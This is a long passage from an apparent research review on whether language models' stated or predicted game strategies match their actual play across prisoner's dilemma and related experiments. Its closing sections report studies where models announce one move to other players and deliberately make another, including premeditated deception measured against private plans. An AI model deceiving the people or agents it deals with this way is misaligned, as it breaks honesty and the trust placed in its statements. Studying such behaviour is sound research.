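| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | GRIM |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | WSLS | GRIM |
| "Think about winning" | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | WSLS | GRIM |
| "Play like a pro" | WSLS | little change | little change | little change | GRIM |
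| "Think about fair outcomes" | Forgiver | near ALLC | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | Forgiver | near ALLC | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | ALLC | Forgiver | ALLC | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint" | ALLC | ALLC | ALLC | ALLC | Forgiver |

Four of the five models went from almost constant defection to constant cooperation, depending on the sentence. A person who agreed to exploit the other player would also defect, so this change doesn't make the models erratic. The sentences that give the least direction produce more informative results.

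The instruction "Maximize your own number of points" adds little to a prompt that already describes the final reward as the total number of points. Yet Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o always cooperated after mutual cooperation without the instruction, and defected almost constantly with it. If a researcher asked a model which rule it would follow to maximize its own points, then ran the game without that instruction, the model could describe constant defection and then cooperate solely because the wording differed.

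"Play like a pro" is vaguer still. It barely affected three of the models, but it moved Claude from Forgiver to WSLS and Llama from a forgiving version of tit-for-tat to GRIM. Forgiver and WSLS differ only in what they do after exploiting the other player, so the average difference over the five situations is only about 0.2. That is still a sizeable error to attribute to a model's poor self-knowledge when four extra words caused it.

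### Settings, labels and languages

Older models showed this sensitivity too. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play four games in five settings, including a summit between heads of state, a meeting between chief executives and a chat between friends. They ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times per model. Defecting always earned a player more in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperating always earned more in Prisoner's Delight. In the other two games, the better move depended on what the other player did.

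GPT-3.5 mostly defected, and the setting influenced its choices more than the payoffs did. GPT-4 mostly followed the payoffs, except when the setting was a chat between friends, where it always cooperated, even in the prisoner's dilemma. Its explanations cited the value of a long-term relationship, although the game's description gave no reason to expect one.

Lorè and Heydari conclude that GPT-4 gives more weight to a game's structure than to its setting. That is true on average, but the friendship setting scored 0.161 on their measure of importance for GPT-4 and 0.016 for GPT-3.5. The setting ranked higher for GPT-3.5 because no factor affected that model much. A more capable model may understand the payoffs better and also respond more strongly to a cue about friendship.

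Changing only the names of the moves is a cleaner test than changing the setting, because a setting can give a player real information, such as whether they are likely to meet the other player again. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) ran one version of a 16-round prisoner's dilemma in which they renamed "cooperate" and "defect" to "stag" and "hare" but kept the payoffs. The new names come from the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best response to a cooperator.

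The stronger models played much as before. Mistral Large became less consistent and took longer to adapt to its opponent. When the researchers introduced the stag hunt's payoffs, many models shifted towards cooperation, so for the stronger models, incentives seem to have mattered more than names. But most conditions had only five runs, too few to rule out moderate effects of the names.

The differences between studies are larger. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to defect when Georgousis and colleagues had it play a copy of itself. In Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, the same model cooperated with its copy in every round, even when it knew which round was the last. The studies used different payoffs, labels and instructions, so wording may explain only part of the contrast. Still, a correct prediction of how the model would play under one study's prompt would have been wrong under the other's.

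Translating a prompt changes nearly every word but is supposed to leave the game the same. In their study of strategy classifiers, Huynh and colleagues had groups of three copies of the same model play a ten-round public-goods game in English and Vietnamese. When told to be cooperative, the models generally contributed more often in English. The difference was largest for GPT-4o, at 29 percentage points, and almost zero for Mistral Large. When told to be selfish, all three models tested contributed about 2% of the time or less in both languages, which left hardly any room for a difference.

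These averages come from only six to ten runs per condition, and the paper's results for the prisoner's dilemma contradict each other. The main text associates Vietnamese with more constant defection, but the appendix reports the most constant defection in English and the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese. Some of the difference may also come from misreading, since Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have tried to maximize penalties it was supposed to minimize in one Vietnamese condition. The evidence supports an effect of language, but not a simple rule about which language makes models more cooperative.

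Huynh and colleagues also found that the player mentioned first in the prompt was more likely to defect constantly, and the other player was more likely to cooperate or reciprocate. A model's prediction could therefore be wrong simply because the question didn't specify which player the model would be.

### The form of the answer

In Blount and Bazerman's ultimatum experiment, the lowest offer people would accept depended on whether they named an amount or judged offers one by one. Wang and colleagues found that the answer format affects models' decisions too. They had four models make five decisions in dictator, ultimatum and public-goods games and a risk task, first by giving any number and then by choosing from 21 listed options. The change in format made a statistically significant difference in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision.

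Some of these differences were unavoidable. The listed options went up in steps of $5, so GPT-4o could not repeat the $1 minimum it had always named in the ultimatum game. Because that answer had never varied, even a tiny shift would count as significant. The 11 significant results therefore show that the format often affects the answers, but the effects may be small.

They do show that a researcher should collect predictions and moves on the same scale. If GPT-4o predicted its minimum from the list and then named an amount without the list, its prediction would be at least $1 off, however well it could otherwise predict its own behaviour.

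Wang and colleagues also gave the models personas that specified an age, gender, education level, ethnicity or occupation. The personas significantly changed 36% of the decisions, and occupation had the most influence. Ultimatum responders were the most sensitive, with significant changes in 52% of comparisons, against 12.5% for public-goods contributions. Researchers who study self-prediction may therefore be comparing two personas when they ask "What would you, an AI model, accept?" and then tell the model that it is a player in an experiment.

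### Predictions and moves under two names

None of these experiments had models predict their own moves, so they show that wording changes play but not whether it creates a gap between predicted and actual play. A model could be extremely sensitive to wording and still predict every move correctly, as long as its predictions changed along with its play.

To separate the two possibilities, a researcher needs to measure predictions and moves twice, once when the game is described neutrally and once when it is given a name. In this example, with invented numbers, three models play identically and differ only in their predictions.

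| Cooperation rate | Neutral game | "Wall Street Game" | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models' actual play | 80% | 40% | −40 |
| Model A's prediction | 80% | 40% | −40 |
| Model B's prediction | 75% | 65% | −10 |
| Model C's prediction | 50% | 10% | −40 |

Model A is highly sensitive to the name but has no gap. Model B predicts 5 points too little cooperation in the neutral game and 25 points too much in the named game, so the name shifts its error by 25 − (−5) = 30 points. Statisticians call this difference between differences an interaction, and it isolates the part of the gap that the name produces. Model C has a large gap, but its predictions are 30 points too low under both descriptions, so its interaction is zero and the name can't be the cause.

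The calculation has to use signed errors because Model B switches from underestimating cooperation to overestimating it. Subtracting its absolute errors, 5 and 25 points, would give 20 and hide that change.

The example also shows how a careless comparison can create a gap. If a researcher asks Model A how it would play the neutral game and then has it play the Wall Street Game, its prediction will be 40 points too high, even though it can predict its play in each game exactly. Gu and colleagues' comparison of general principles with specific situations has this problem.

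Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a simple gap, because it combines the sampling errors of four frequencies. With 50 runs per measurement, Model B's 30 points would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 25 points. With 200 runs, the margin would be about 12.5. A researcher who found no significant interaction with 50 runs per measurement could not conclude that the name had little effect.

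Liberman and colleagues came close to this design with people. According to Coconote's *The Name of the Game* (2025), a set of reading notes on the paper, their third study asked people to predict their own and other people's moves when the game had different names. Like Model B, people expected the name to matter less than it did. Drawing their attention to the contrast between the names made their predictions more accurate, but they still underestimated the effect. Because the study was a questionnaire, it doesn't compare each person's predictions with their own moves.

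No published study seems to have taken all four measurements with a language model. A study that does so should use only one name in each conversation, because a model given both names may infer that the name is supposed to matter.

People may find the effect of a game's label hard to foresee because it depends on what they expect others to do. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* reviews earlier work and notes that labels seem to change players' beliefs about whether the other player will cooperate. Those beliefs may then affect the choices of people who are willing to cooperate only if others do.

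This could also explain why the same names sometimes have the opposite effect. In *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024) studied a game in which one player contributes before the others. Contributions were lowest when they called it the Community game and described the players as first and second movers, mainly because the player who went first gave less. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), reported higher contributions overall under the Wall Street name, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs.

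The question that asks a model to predict its play should therefore describe the opponent as fully as the game does. If it leaves the opponent out, the model may correctly predict how it would treat a cooperative stranger, then play against an opponent whose description suggests a ruthless trader.

### Differences that remain

A model that is sensitive to wording can still have something stable to report. Pal and colleagues compared their models across 15 versions of the game without a competitive or altruistic instruction. Each model's exact probabilities of cooperating changed with the prompt, but some differences between models persisted. On average, Gemini and GPT-4o kept defecting after they had exploited the other player, while Claude and Llama tended to return to cooperation. After the other player had exploited them, only Llama showed any willingness to cooperate.

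How a model responds to wording can itself be characteristic of that model. A single sentence changes Llama's play less than it changes the other models' play. Llama was among the most cooperative models under the competitive sentences, playing GRIM for three of the four, but it was the only model that didn't always cooperate when told "Be a saint". Calling it more cooperative than the others would therefore be wrong for half of the table. A model with good self-knowledge should be able to predict how strongly a sentence will affect its play.

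A model's strategy can thus depend on the wording of the prompt, just as it can depend on the payoffs or the other player's last move. "I cooperate unless the instructions mention winning" could be an accurate description of such a model, while "I cooperate" would leave out the condition. People's choices also depend on wording, but people mostly stick to their plans when the description of the task stays the same.

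The fairest test is therefore to ask for a prediction while quoting the whole game prompt, including the added sentence. If the predictions change as much as the moves do, the sentence does affect play, but there is no real gap between what the models say they will play and what they play. Binder and colleagues' models partly tracked changes in their own behaviour, but further training caused those changes, and a model might track them without tracking the effect of a sentence in a quoted prompt.

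Model C's constant 30-point error could come from the wording of the prediction question, so the researcher still needs to test the wording separately by paraphrasing the question. If ten versions gave predictions between 45% and 55% for the neutral game, the choice of version could hardly explain a 30-point error, but it could if the predictions ranged from 20% to 80%. Gu and colleagues averaged 11 versions of each general question and still found large deviations, so an unlucky phrasing probably didn't cause most of them, although the difference between general and specific questions may have.

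A model whose predictions are wrong under every reasonable wording, including those that quote the game in full, can't foresee its moves, whatever the reason. A defender of the wording view could respond that every paraphrase is still a question, and that answering a question always differs from playing. But the view would then lose its distinctive claim, that the gap depends on how the question is worded.

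## Do models follow the repeated-game rules they declare?

Tit-for-tat specifies a move for every possible history, so a model's claim to play it is easy to check in principle. A researcher asks the model for its rule in one conversation, then writes histories for which that rule and alternative rules prescribe different moves. The researcher shows the model each history many times, each time in a new conversation, and compares its moves with the ones the rule prescribes. The histories can include betrayals that would not occur if both players followed the rule.

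The table gives the move that each of five rules prescribes after each outcome of the last round, with the player's own move first.

| Last round | ALLC | TFT | GRIM | WSLS | Forgiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | C | C | C | C | C |
| CD | C | D | D | D | D |
| DC | C | C | D | D | C |
| DD | C | D | D | C | C |

After a betrayal (CD), ALLC responds differently from the other four rules, but those four differ from one another only after the player has defected. None of the four defects first, so a history in which the model defects against a partner that has only cooperated contradicts all four.

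Two-round histories avoid this problem, and two of them are enough to tell TFT, GRIM, WSLS and Forgiver apart. In both, the model cooperates in round one and the other player defects. All four rules then prescribe defection in round two, so showing the model defecting there contradicts none of them. The histories differ only in the other player's round-two move. In round three, TFT cooperates only if the other player cooperated in round two, WSLS only if the other player defected again, Forgiver in either case and GRIM in neither.

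### Rules measured without a declaration

Pal and colleagues carried out the second half of this test in January 2026, using their invented previous rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 matched Forgiver in all 250 trials, 50 for each situation, and GPT-4o matched GRIM in all 250. GPT-5 fell between WSLS and Forgiver, cooperating in 27 of 50 trials after it exploited the other player. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to WSLS, but cooperated in only 41 of 50 opening rounds and 21 of 50 rounds after mutual defection. Llama 3.3 played the forgiving version of tit-for-tat described earlier.

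Most of the models ran at temperature zero, so the 50 trials are closer to repeats than to independent draws. A score of 50 out of 50 shows that the model's most likely answer is stable.

The prompt ended by telling the models to give one character and no explanation, so the experiment shows their rules but doesn't test whether they could have stated them. Neither GPT-4o nor Claude follows tit-for-tat, although it would have been a natural guess for any of these models. GPT-4o is harsher than tit-for-tat because it keeps defecting after it has exploited a cooperator, while Claude is kinder because it cooperates after mutual defection. Predicting tit-for-tat gives the same average distance of 0.2 over the five situations for both models, so a score should come with the separate results for each situation.

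A declaration also has to specify the game, because a model's strategy can change with the payoffs and with the stated chance that the game will end. When Pal and colleagues stated a probability that the game would end after each round, Llama switched to GRIM, even if that probability was only 1%. Claude stayed with Forgiver even at 50%. In other versions, mutual cooperation paid 10 points, mutual defection paid *x*, and defecting against a cooperator paid 10 + *x*. As *x* rose, GPT-4o moved from WSLS to GRIM, and GPT-5 moved from Forgiver towards constant defection.

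The researchers also showed the models the last two rounds instead of one. When both players had cooperated in the last round, four models always cooperated, whatever had happened in the round before. Claude defected if the other player had exploited it in the earlier round, which Forgiver would not do. Claude may be following a rule of punishing each betrayal once, since in this history it has not yet punished the betrayal. With only one round of history, that rule looks the same as Forgiver. However, this two-round history would not arise from Claude's own play, because Claude always defected straight after a betrayal in the one-round test.

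Finally, the models played ten-round games in all 15 pairings, including against copies of themselves. When they were told the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When they were told it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. These results are consistent with almost any cooperative rule the models might have declared, although the constructed histories had shown clear differences between the models. None of the five rules in the table can describe GPT-5's last-round defection, so a complete declaration would have to include an exception for a known ending.

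### The rules that GPT-5.2 announced

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos collected both announcements and moves. Their 234 participants each played seven repeated games with an 80% chance of another round, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player nothing. Three groups played against GPT-5.2, which started each game with no memory of the earlier ones. In these groups, 54 people had no chat, 72 could chat before the first round of each game, and 54 could chat before every round. The remaining 54 participants played and chatted with one another.

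Participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one chat per game and 85% with chat before every round. With a human partner and chat before every round, they cooperated in 76% of rounds. Their estimated strategies changed more than their cooperation rates did. With chat before every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat against people and unconditional cooperation against the AI, each at about 40%.

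A program sorted the messages into strategies by matching phrases. It agreed with the final human label in 87% of test cases, while the two human coders initially agreed with each other in 77%. A statement counted as grim trigger only if it said the punishment would be permanent. The table compares the AI's announcements with the strategies that SFEM, the estimation method described earlier, fitted to its moves. All figures are percentages.

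| Strategy | Announced, one chat | Fitted, one chat | Announced, chat every round | Fitted, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 51.3 | 47.3 | 51.4 | 64.2 |
| GRIM | 17.2 | 42.9 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ALLC | 0.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 23.3 |
| WSLS | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 12.4 |
| Punish for two rounds | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Conditional, details missing | 28.3 | – | 26.1 | – |
| No identifiable rule | 1.8 | – | 19.6 | – |

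With one chat per game, the AI seems to have punished more harshly than it announced. It announced grim trigger in 17% of chats, but the SFEM estimate of how often it played grim trigger is 43%. Much of that gap may not be real. In the test cases, the program misclassified 6 of 18 grim-trigger statements as conditional rules with missing details, so the true share of announcements could be about 26%. The 43% estimate has a standard error of about 10 points, so anything from 24% to 62% is plausible. An AI that announced a conditional rule without saying how long it would punish could also play grim trigger without contradicting itself.

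SFEM also had little data for telling TFT from GRIM. Only 15.8% of rounds in this treatment came after a defection, and fewer still could separate the two rules, because both retaliate immediately and differ only once the partner has returned to cooperation. A five-round game often ends before that happens. The combined figures for the two rules are therefore more reliable than the split between them. TFT and GRIM account for 90% of the fitted play, and 97% of the announcements were TFT, GRIM or an unspecified conditional rule. GPT-5.2 said that its cooperation depended on its partner's, and its moves fit that description.

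### How often GPT-5.2 kept to its rules

Anwar and Georgalos also checked each announcement against the moves that followed. With one chat per game, the opening move matched the announced rule after 257 of 268 statements of tit-for-tat and 89 of 101 statements of grim trigger. These counts include both the AI and people, but the AI made 250 of the tit-for-tat statements and 84 of the grim-trigger ones. Even if every mismatch was the AI's, its opening move matched at least about 96% of the time for tit-for-tat and 86% for grim trigger.

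This is weak evidence that the AI follows its announcements, because both rules open with cooperation. In the treatment without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of 98% to 100% of games. Someone who always guessed "cooperate" without reading the chat would have predicted the first move just as well.

Over whole games, 95.8% of moves matched the announced tit-for-tat strategy, with 46 mismatches in 1,092 rounds. Tit-for-tat differs from always cooperating only after the opponent defects. If 15.8% of the rounds came after a defection, that would be about 173 rounds. If all 46 mismatches fell in those rounds, the match rate there would be only 73%.

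For the treatment with chat before every round, Anwar and Georgalos report the AI's results separately. The AI's next move matched 390 of its 436 tit-for-tat statements (89%), 12 of its 14 grim-trigger statements, and 196 of its 198 statements of a conditional rule with missing details. The last figure overstates the AI's consistency, because the researchers excluded 24 more such statements where the partner had just defected and the announcement did not determine a response.

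The 89% is similar to the rates at which people keep to their plans. Like many of those people, GPT-5.2 could refer back to its plan when it moved, because its announcement was still in the conversation.

Punishment was less reliable. In 108 cases, a player threatened to punish defection when the partner had defected in the previous round, but the player then defected in only half of them. The paper's abstract attributes this to the participants, but its appendix shows that the AI made 544 of the 558 threats in this treatment and people made only 14. The AI therefore made the threat in at least 94 of the 108 cases, and it followed through somewhere between 43% and 57% of the time.

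The AI was not necessarily bluffing. The chat took place after the partner's defection and before the next move, so a threat could have been about what the AI would do if the partner defected again. If the AI wrote, "Let's both cooperate now, but if you defect again, I'll defect next round," cooperating now would be consistent with that message, but the scoring would count it as an unfulfilled threat. Anwar and Georgalos recognise a similar problem with offers to forgive, which preceded cooperation in only 49% of cases. The speaker had typically announced one more defection before returning to cooperation.

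In the treatment without chat, GPT-5.2 punished almost every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, which supports this explanation. It was evidently able to retaliate, and the chance to talk after a defection probably made it more forgiving. Coding each threat by the round it referred to would show how many the AI failed to carry out.

First defections are easier to judge because neither TFT nor GRIM allows them. In the treatments with chat, the AI defected first in 3% to 13% of the games where cooperation broke down. The 13% is from the treatment with one chat per game, and amounts to only about 18 of its 504 games.

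### A declaration that the partner never sees

Private declarations are better evidence of what a model expects to do than messages to a partner, which can mislead. Before a 30-round game, Tirapongprasert and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B privately write down the strategy it intended to follow. The prompt said that the opponent would never see this text and that the model would not get it back. The model then played without access to the text.

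The experiment also produced many off-path histories, because the software flipped each player's chosen move with 10% probability. At least one flip therefore occurred in 19% of rounds. The researchers recorded both the intended and the flipped moves, so a flip needn't count as a broken rule.

They then replayed the games against a library of published strategies. Harsh variants of tit-for-tat fitted the neutral version of Gemma best when the players couldn't exchange messages, and more forgiving variants fitted best when they could. With messages, the model's chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. A model that accurately predicted its own play would have declared a harsher rule for the games without messages than for the games with them.

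The paper does not report whether Gemma followed the rules it declared. The comparison would work only for the neutral players, because the declaration prompt contained only the rules of the game, not the later instructions to be benevolent or deceptive. The neutral players would still provide 60 declarations in each condition, each with 30 intended moves to check.

### Strategies written in words and run as code

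One way to make a model's moves match its declared rule is to have a program play the rule. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in words. The researchers asked for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three styles of prompt, and collected 225 from each model. GPT-4o then turned the descriptions into Python programs, which played 1,000-round matches. The researchers fixed bugs by hand where the intention was clear, and otherwise replaced the strategy.

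The programs largely behaved as requested. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated in 100% of rounds with one another and in 37% with aggressive ones. Its aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% to 30% of rounds against every type of opponent. The neutral strategies were almost indistinguishable from the cooperative ones. So models can write a coherent rule when asked, but this doesn't show that they would follow it, because the program makes every move. Experiments in which people write a plan that is then played for them have the same limitation.

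The programs would be more useful for checking whether models follow their declared rules. A researcher could give a model and its own program the same histories and count how often their moves differ. Because a program has to specify a move in every situation, this would work even for a model that had only said "I'll respond to how you play." Programs can also represent rules that don't fit the table at the start of this section. For example, Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals, and some of its aggressive ones offered cooperation after a long run of mutual defection.

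When GPT-4o translates Claude's description into a program, a mismatch between the program and Claude's moves could be GPT-4o's mistake. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar procedure, but keeps strategically mistaken logic as long as the program runs, because the mistakes are part of the model's behaviour. That makes sense when one model writes both the description and the program, but less sense when a second model may have introduced the mistakes.

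Some rules also depend on more than the history of moves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each program can read its opponent's code, so a test of a declared strategy would have to vary the opponent's code as well as the opponent's moves.

### Rules that require randomising

Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random, so that an accident doesn't lead to endless retaliation. A model that declares such a rule has to make the right kind of move at the right frequency, and language models are bad at matching a frequency.

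*Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) gives an early example from matching pennies. In this game, each player picks heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each side half the time. Mistral v0.3 stated this correctly but chose heads in 78% of 1,000 runs, and in 82% when prompted to play the equilibrium. When asked to make its choice in code, it wrote a program that chose each side with equal probability. It wrote the same program after Silva changed the payoffs so that it should have chosen heads only 20% of the time.

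Newer models still have this problem. In November 2026, Foster told six models to reason and then choose one of two letters with a stated probability, using nine values from 1% to 99%. When the two letters' probabilities differed, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always chose the more likely letter, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. The six models missed the nine targets by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 for a player who always picks the more likely letter and splits evenly when the two are equal. With a tool that supplied random numbers, the models missed by 0.9 to 3 points, about what chance alone would produce.

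Foster, not the models, set the probabilities here. But a model that can't follow a stated probability is unlikely to do better with one it has declared itself. A model that declares it will forgive a third of defections may well forgive none. Its play after a defection would then differ from its declaration by 33 percentage points, even though "defect" is the most likely move in both.

Models make a different error when they can see their earlier choices, as they can in repeated games. When told to choose a letter a third of the time, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-choice sequences. Random draws would do that in about 12 of the 48. A model that forgave in such a regular pattern could do so at the right overall rate and still be predictable, and a partner who noticed the pattern could time defections to exploit it.

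Foster also had the models play a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. In all 48 sampled replies, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then added, "But since I have to pick one". No single choice can contradict a declared probability, so a failure to follow it shows only over many runs. In the role where equal odds were correct, 72 prompts had prizes that favoured one action. For 65 of them, Gemma gave the same answer in all 40 runs of each prompt.

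The random-number tool helped only the models that used it. Haiku used it in nearly every game. Gemma used it in only 7% of the games with the larger prizes, although it had followed the stated probabilities almost perfectly with the same tool. Gemma therefore failed in the game because it did not try to randomise.

### Moves that the model did not make

In a constructed history, the moves attributed to the model are ones it never made. A person would notice, but a model has only the record in its prompt. If a real game and an invented one produce the same text, the model cooperates with the same probability after both. An invented history can make the test unfair only if it contains text that real play would not produce.

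Pal and colleagues' one-round histories have this weakness. GPT-4o opened with cooperation and kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, so it would not normally exploit an innocent partner. When it reads that it exploited one, it might defect again because it assumes the partner betrayed it earlier, which would fit GRIM. The prompt leaves room for this assumption because it mentions several rounds but describes only the last. GPT-4o might also just repeat its supposed last move. The one-round answers can't distinguish these explanations, which is another reason to prefer two-round histories that begin with a betrayal.

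An invented record can also leave out things that affect play. GPT-5.2 retaliated less when it could talk to its partner after a defection, so a list of moves alone would poorly predict its behaviour in those games.

The prompt could explain an out-of-character move as an accident. Gemma's prompt did this by warning that players occasionally take unintended actions. But the warning can change how a model plays. Pal and colleagues mention that GPT-4 otherwise refused to cooperate again after one defection, but became willing to when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player could make mistakes.

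Live games and constructed histories give broadly similar results. In the live matches in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, earlier versions of Claude tended to forgive, while Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. With constructed histories, Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept defecting after exploiting its partner in 49 of 50 trials. The agreement is loose, because the two settings used different models and those in the live matches saw up to 20 rounds of history.

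A direct comparison could use a scripted opponent that cooperates, defects, then either cooperates or defects again, regardless of what the model does. A model following TFT, GRIM, WSLS or Forgiver would cooperate twice and then defect, and its fourth move would distinguish the rules just as the two-round histories do. The researcher could then paste the record of the first three rounds into fresh conversations and ask for the fourth move again. If the model moved differently there, something missing from the record, such as its earlier reasoning or messages, must have affected its play.

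## When a model announces one move and makes another

If a model tells another player what it will do and then does something else, it may have mispredicted its move, or it may have predicted the move correctly and announced a different one. Suppose two diners splitting a bill both say they will order the cheap dish, and both order the expensive one. The first meant to order the cheap dish but changed his mind, while the second had planned to order the expensive one all along. Only the first was wrong about what he would do. A researcher who treats announcements as self-predictions would count both as wrong predictions. GPT-5.2's broken promises to its human partners could be of either kind.

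Researchers have separated the two causes by making the model choose its move before it sends its message, and by recording its private plan before the announcement.

### Messages written after the move

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested 18 models in two-player games with two options. The model chose first and then wrote a message to the other player, who still had to choose. The model's choice was in the conversation when it wrote the message, so a false message couldn't be a wrong prediction of its own choice. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as false only if it clearly named the option the model hadn't chosen.

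All 18 models sent some false messages. Eleven sent significantly more of them in matching pennies, where misleading the other player can raise the sender's payoff, than in a game where every payoff was zero. Eleven also sent more false messages when the other player still had to choose than when that player had already chosen and the message could no longer help.

In matching pennies, the highest rates of playing a different move from the one announced were about 50%. At that rate the message gives the other player no information, which is the best a liar can do against an opponent who expects lies. A model whose messages were unrelated to its moves would also reach 50%, but it would do so in the zero-payoff game as well.

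False messages weren't always attempts to exploit someone. In the stag hunt, 244 messages named the cooperative option when the model had taken the safe one, and only 66 did the reverse. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves in case the other player didn't cooperate.

Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced false messages in eight models and eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo. But the original prompt didn't say what the other player knew. When the prompt made this explicit, Llama 3 70B sent false messages much less often in matching pennies, so some of the effect may depend on that ambiguity.

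### A private plan before the announcement

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, recorded each model's intended move before it announced anything. In each round, every player first writes a private plan, which includes its intended move and what it will say. The players then announce their moves one after another, each seeing the earlier announcements. Finally, each player sees all the announcements and privately chooses its actual move, which need not match the one it announced.

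Comparing the three stages gives four categories, shown here with orders from the shared dinner.

| Plan | Announcement | Move | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | cheap | cheap | fully honest |
| expensive | cheap | cheap | intended deceptive |
| cheap | cheap | expensive | impulsive deviation |
| expensive | cheap | expensive | premeditated deception |

The premeditation rate is the share of broken announcements that already differed from the plan:

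premeditation rate = N(move ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan) / N(move ≠ announcement)

In a game with more than two options, but not in one with only two, a player can plan to contribute 2, announce 5 and contribute 0. The formula counts this as premeditated, but according to the paper's text it shouldn't count, because the plan didn't predict the move.

GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played six games in groups of five copies of the same model. Each group played each game 20 times, with ten rounds each time, so each model made 1,000 moves in each game. After every round, the players saw the results and rated how much they trusted one another. The researchers also ran 108 conditions with mixed groups.

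The share of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude in a game about joint effort to 98.6% for Llama in the El Farol Bar game. In that game, going to the bar pays 10 if fewer than half the players go and loses 5 otherwise, while staying home pays nothing. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the model's private plan already differed from its announcement in over 90% of the broken cases. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 292 of 1,000 announcements, but its plan had differed from the announcement in only 13 of those cases, a premeditation rate of 4.5%.

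The premeditation rate leaves out cases where a player abandons its plan but keeps its announcement, so it doesn't show how well plans predict moves. The four categories do show this in the three games with two options, because there the plan and the move differ exactly when the player is in the "intended deceptive" or "impulsive" category. The table gives percentages.

| Game | Model | Announcement and move differ | Plan and move differ | Premeditation rate |
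|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 96.7 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 98.1 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 98.4 | 0.6 | 99.8 |
| El Farol Bar | GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 38.5 | 32.3 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.6 | 31.6 | 73.8 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 98.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 46.3 | 4.5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.9 | 35.6 | 44.4 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 65.7 | 9.5 | 87.1 |

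GPT-5.2's announcements predict its orders in the Diner's Dilemma very poorly and its choices in the Volunteer's Dilemma much better, whereas its plans are more accurate in the Diner's Dilemma.

### Llama's false announcements in the Diner's Dilemma

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish costs 8 and is worth 10 to the person who eats it, while the cheap dish costs 2 and is worth 5. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more in value but pays only 1.2 more, so they gain 3.8, while the other four lose 4.8 in total. Everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one.

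GPT-5.2's players nearly always announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, earning 2.00 each. Llama's players did the opposite, announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and earned 2.99 on average. The two models' players broke almost the same share of announcements, but when Llama's players broke theirs, the other diners were better off than keeping them would have left them. Even so, Llama's players gave one another an average trust score of 1.07, on a scale where 1 meant that a player "will definitely defect/lie".

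It is unclear why Llama announced the expensive dish. It did something similar in El Farol, where its players said they would go to the bar and then stayed home. The bar was almost always empty and the players earned practically nothing, although two of them could have gone and earned 10 each.

A model's announcements can also become more honest while its play stays the same. Claude players ordered the expensive dish almost every time. They all announced the cheap one in the first round, but only 6% of their announcements were false in the second, and 12% to 28% were false in later rounds. GPT-5.2 kept making false announcements when it played with copies of itself. When it played with four Claudes and announced first, its false announcements fell to 21%. It still earned 2.00, so its orders apparently had not changed.

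### Public goods, round by round

In the public-goods game, each of five players has 5 tokens. The group's contributions are multiplied by 1.5 and split equally, so average earnings are 5 tokens plus half the average contribution. The average contributions below can therefore be calculated from the earnings that Shi and colleagues report.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
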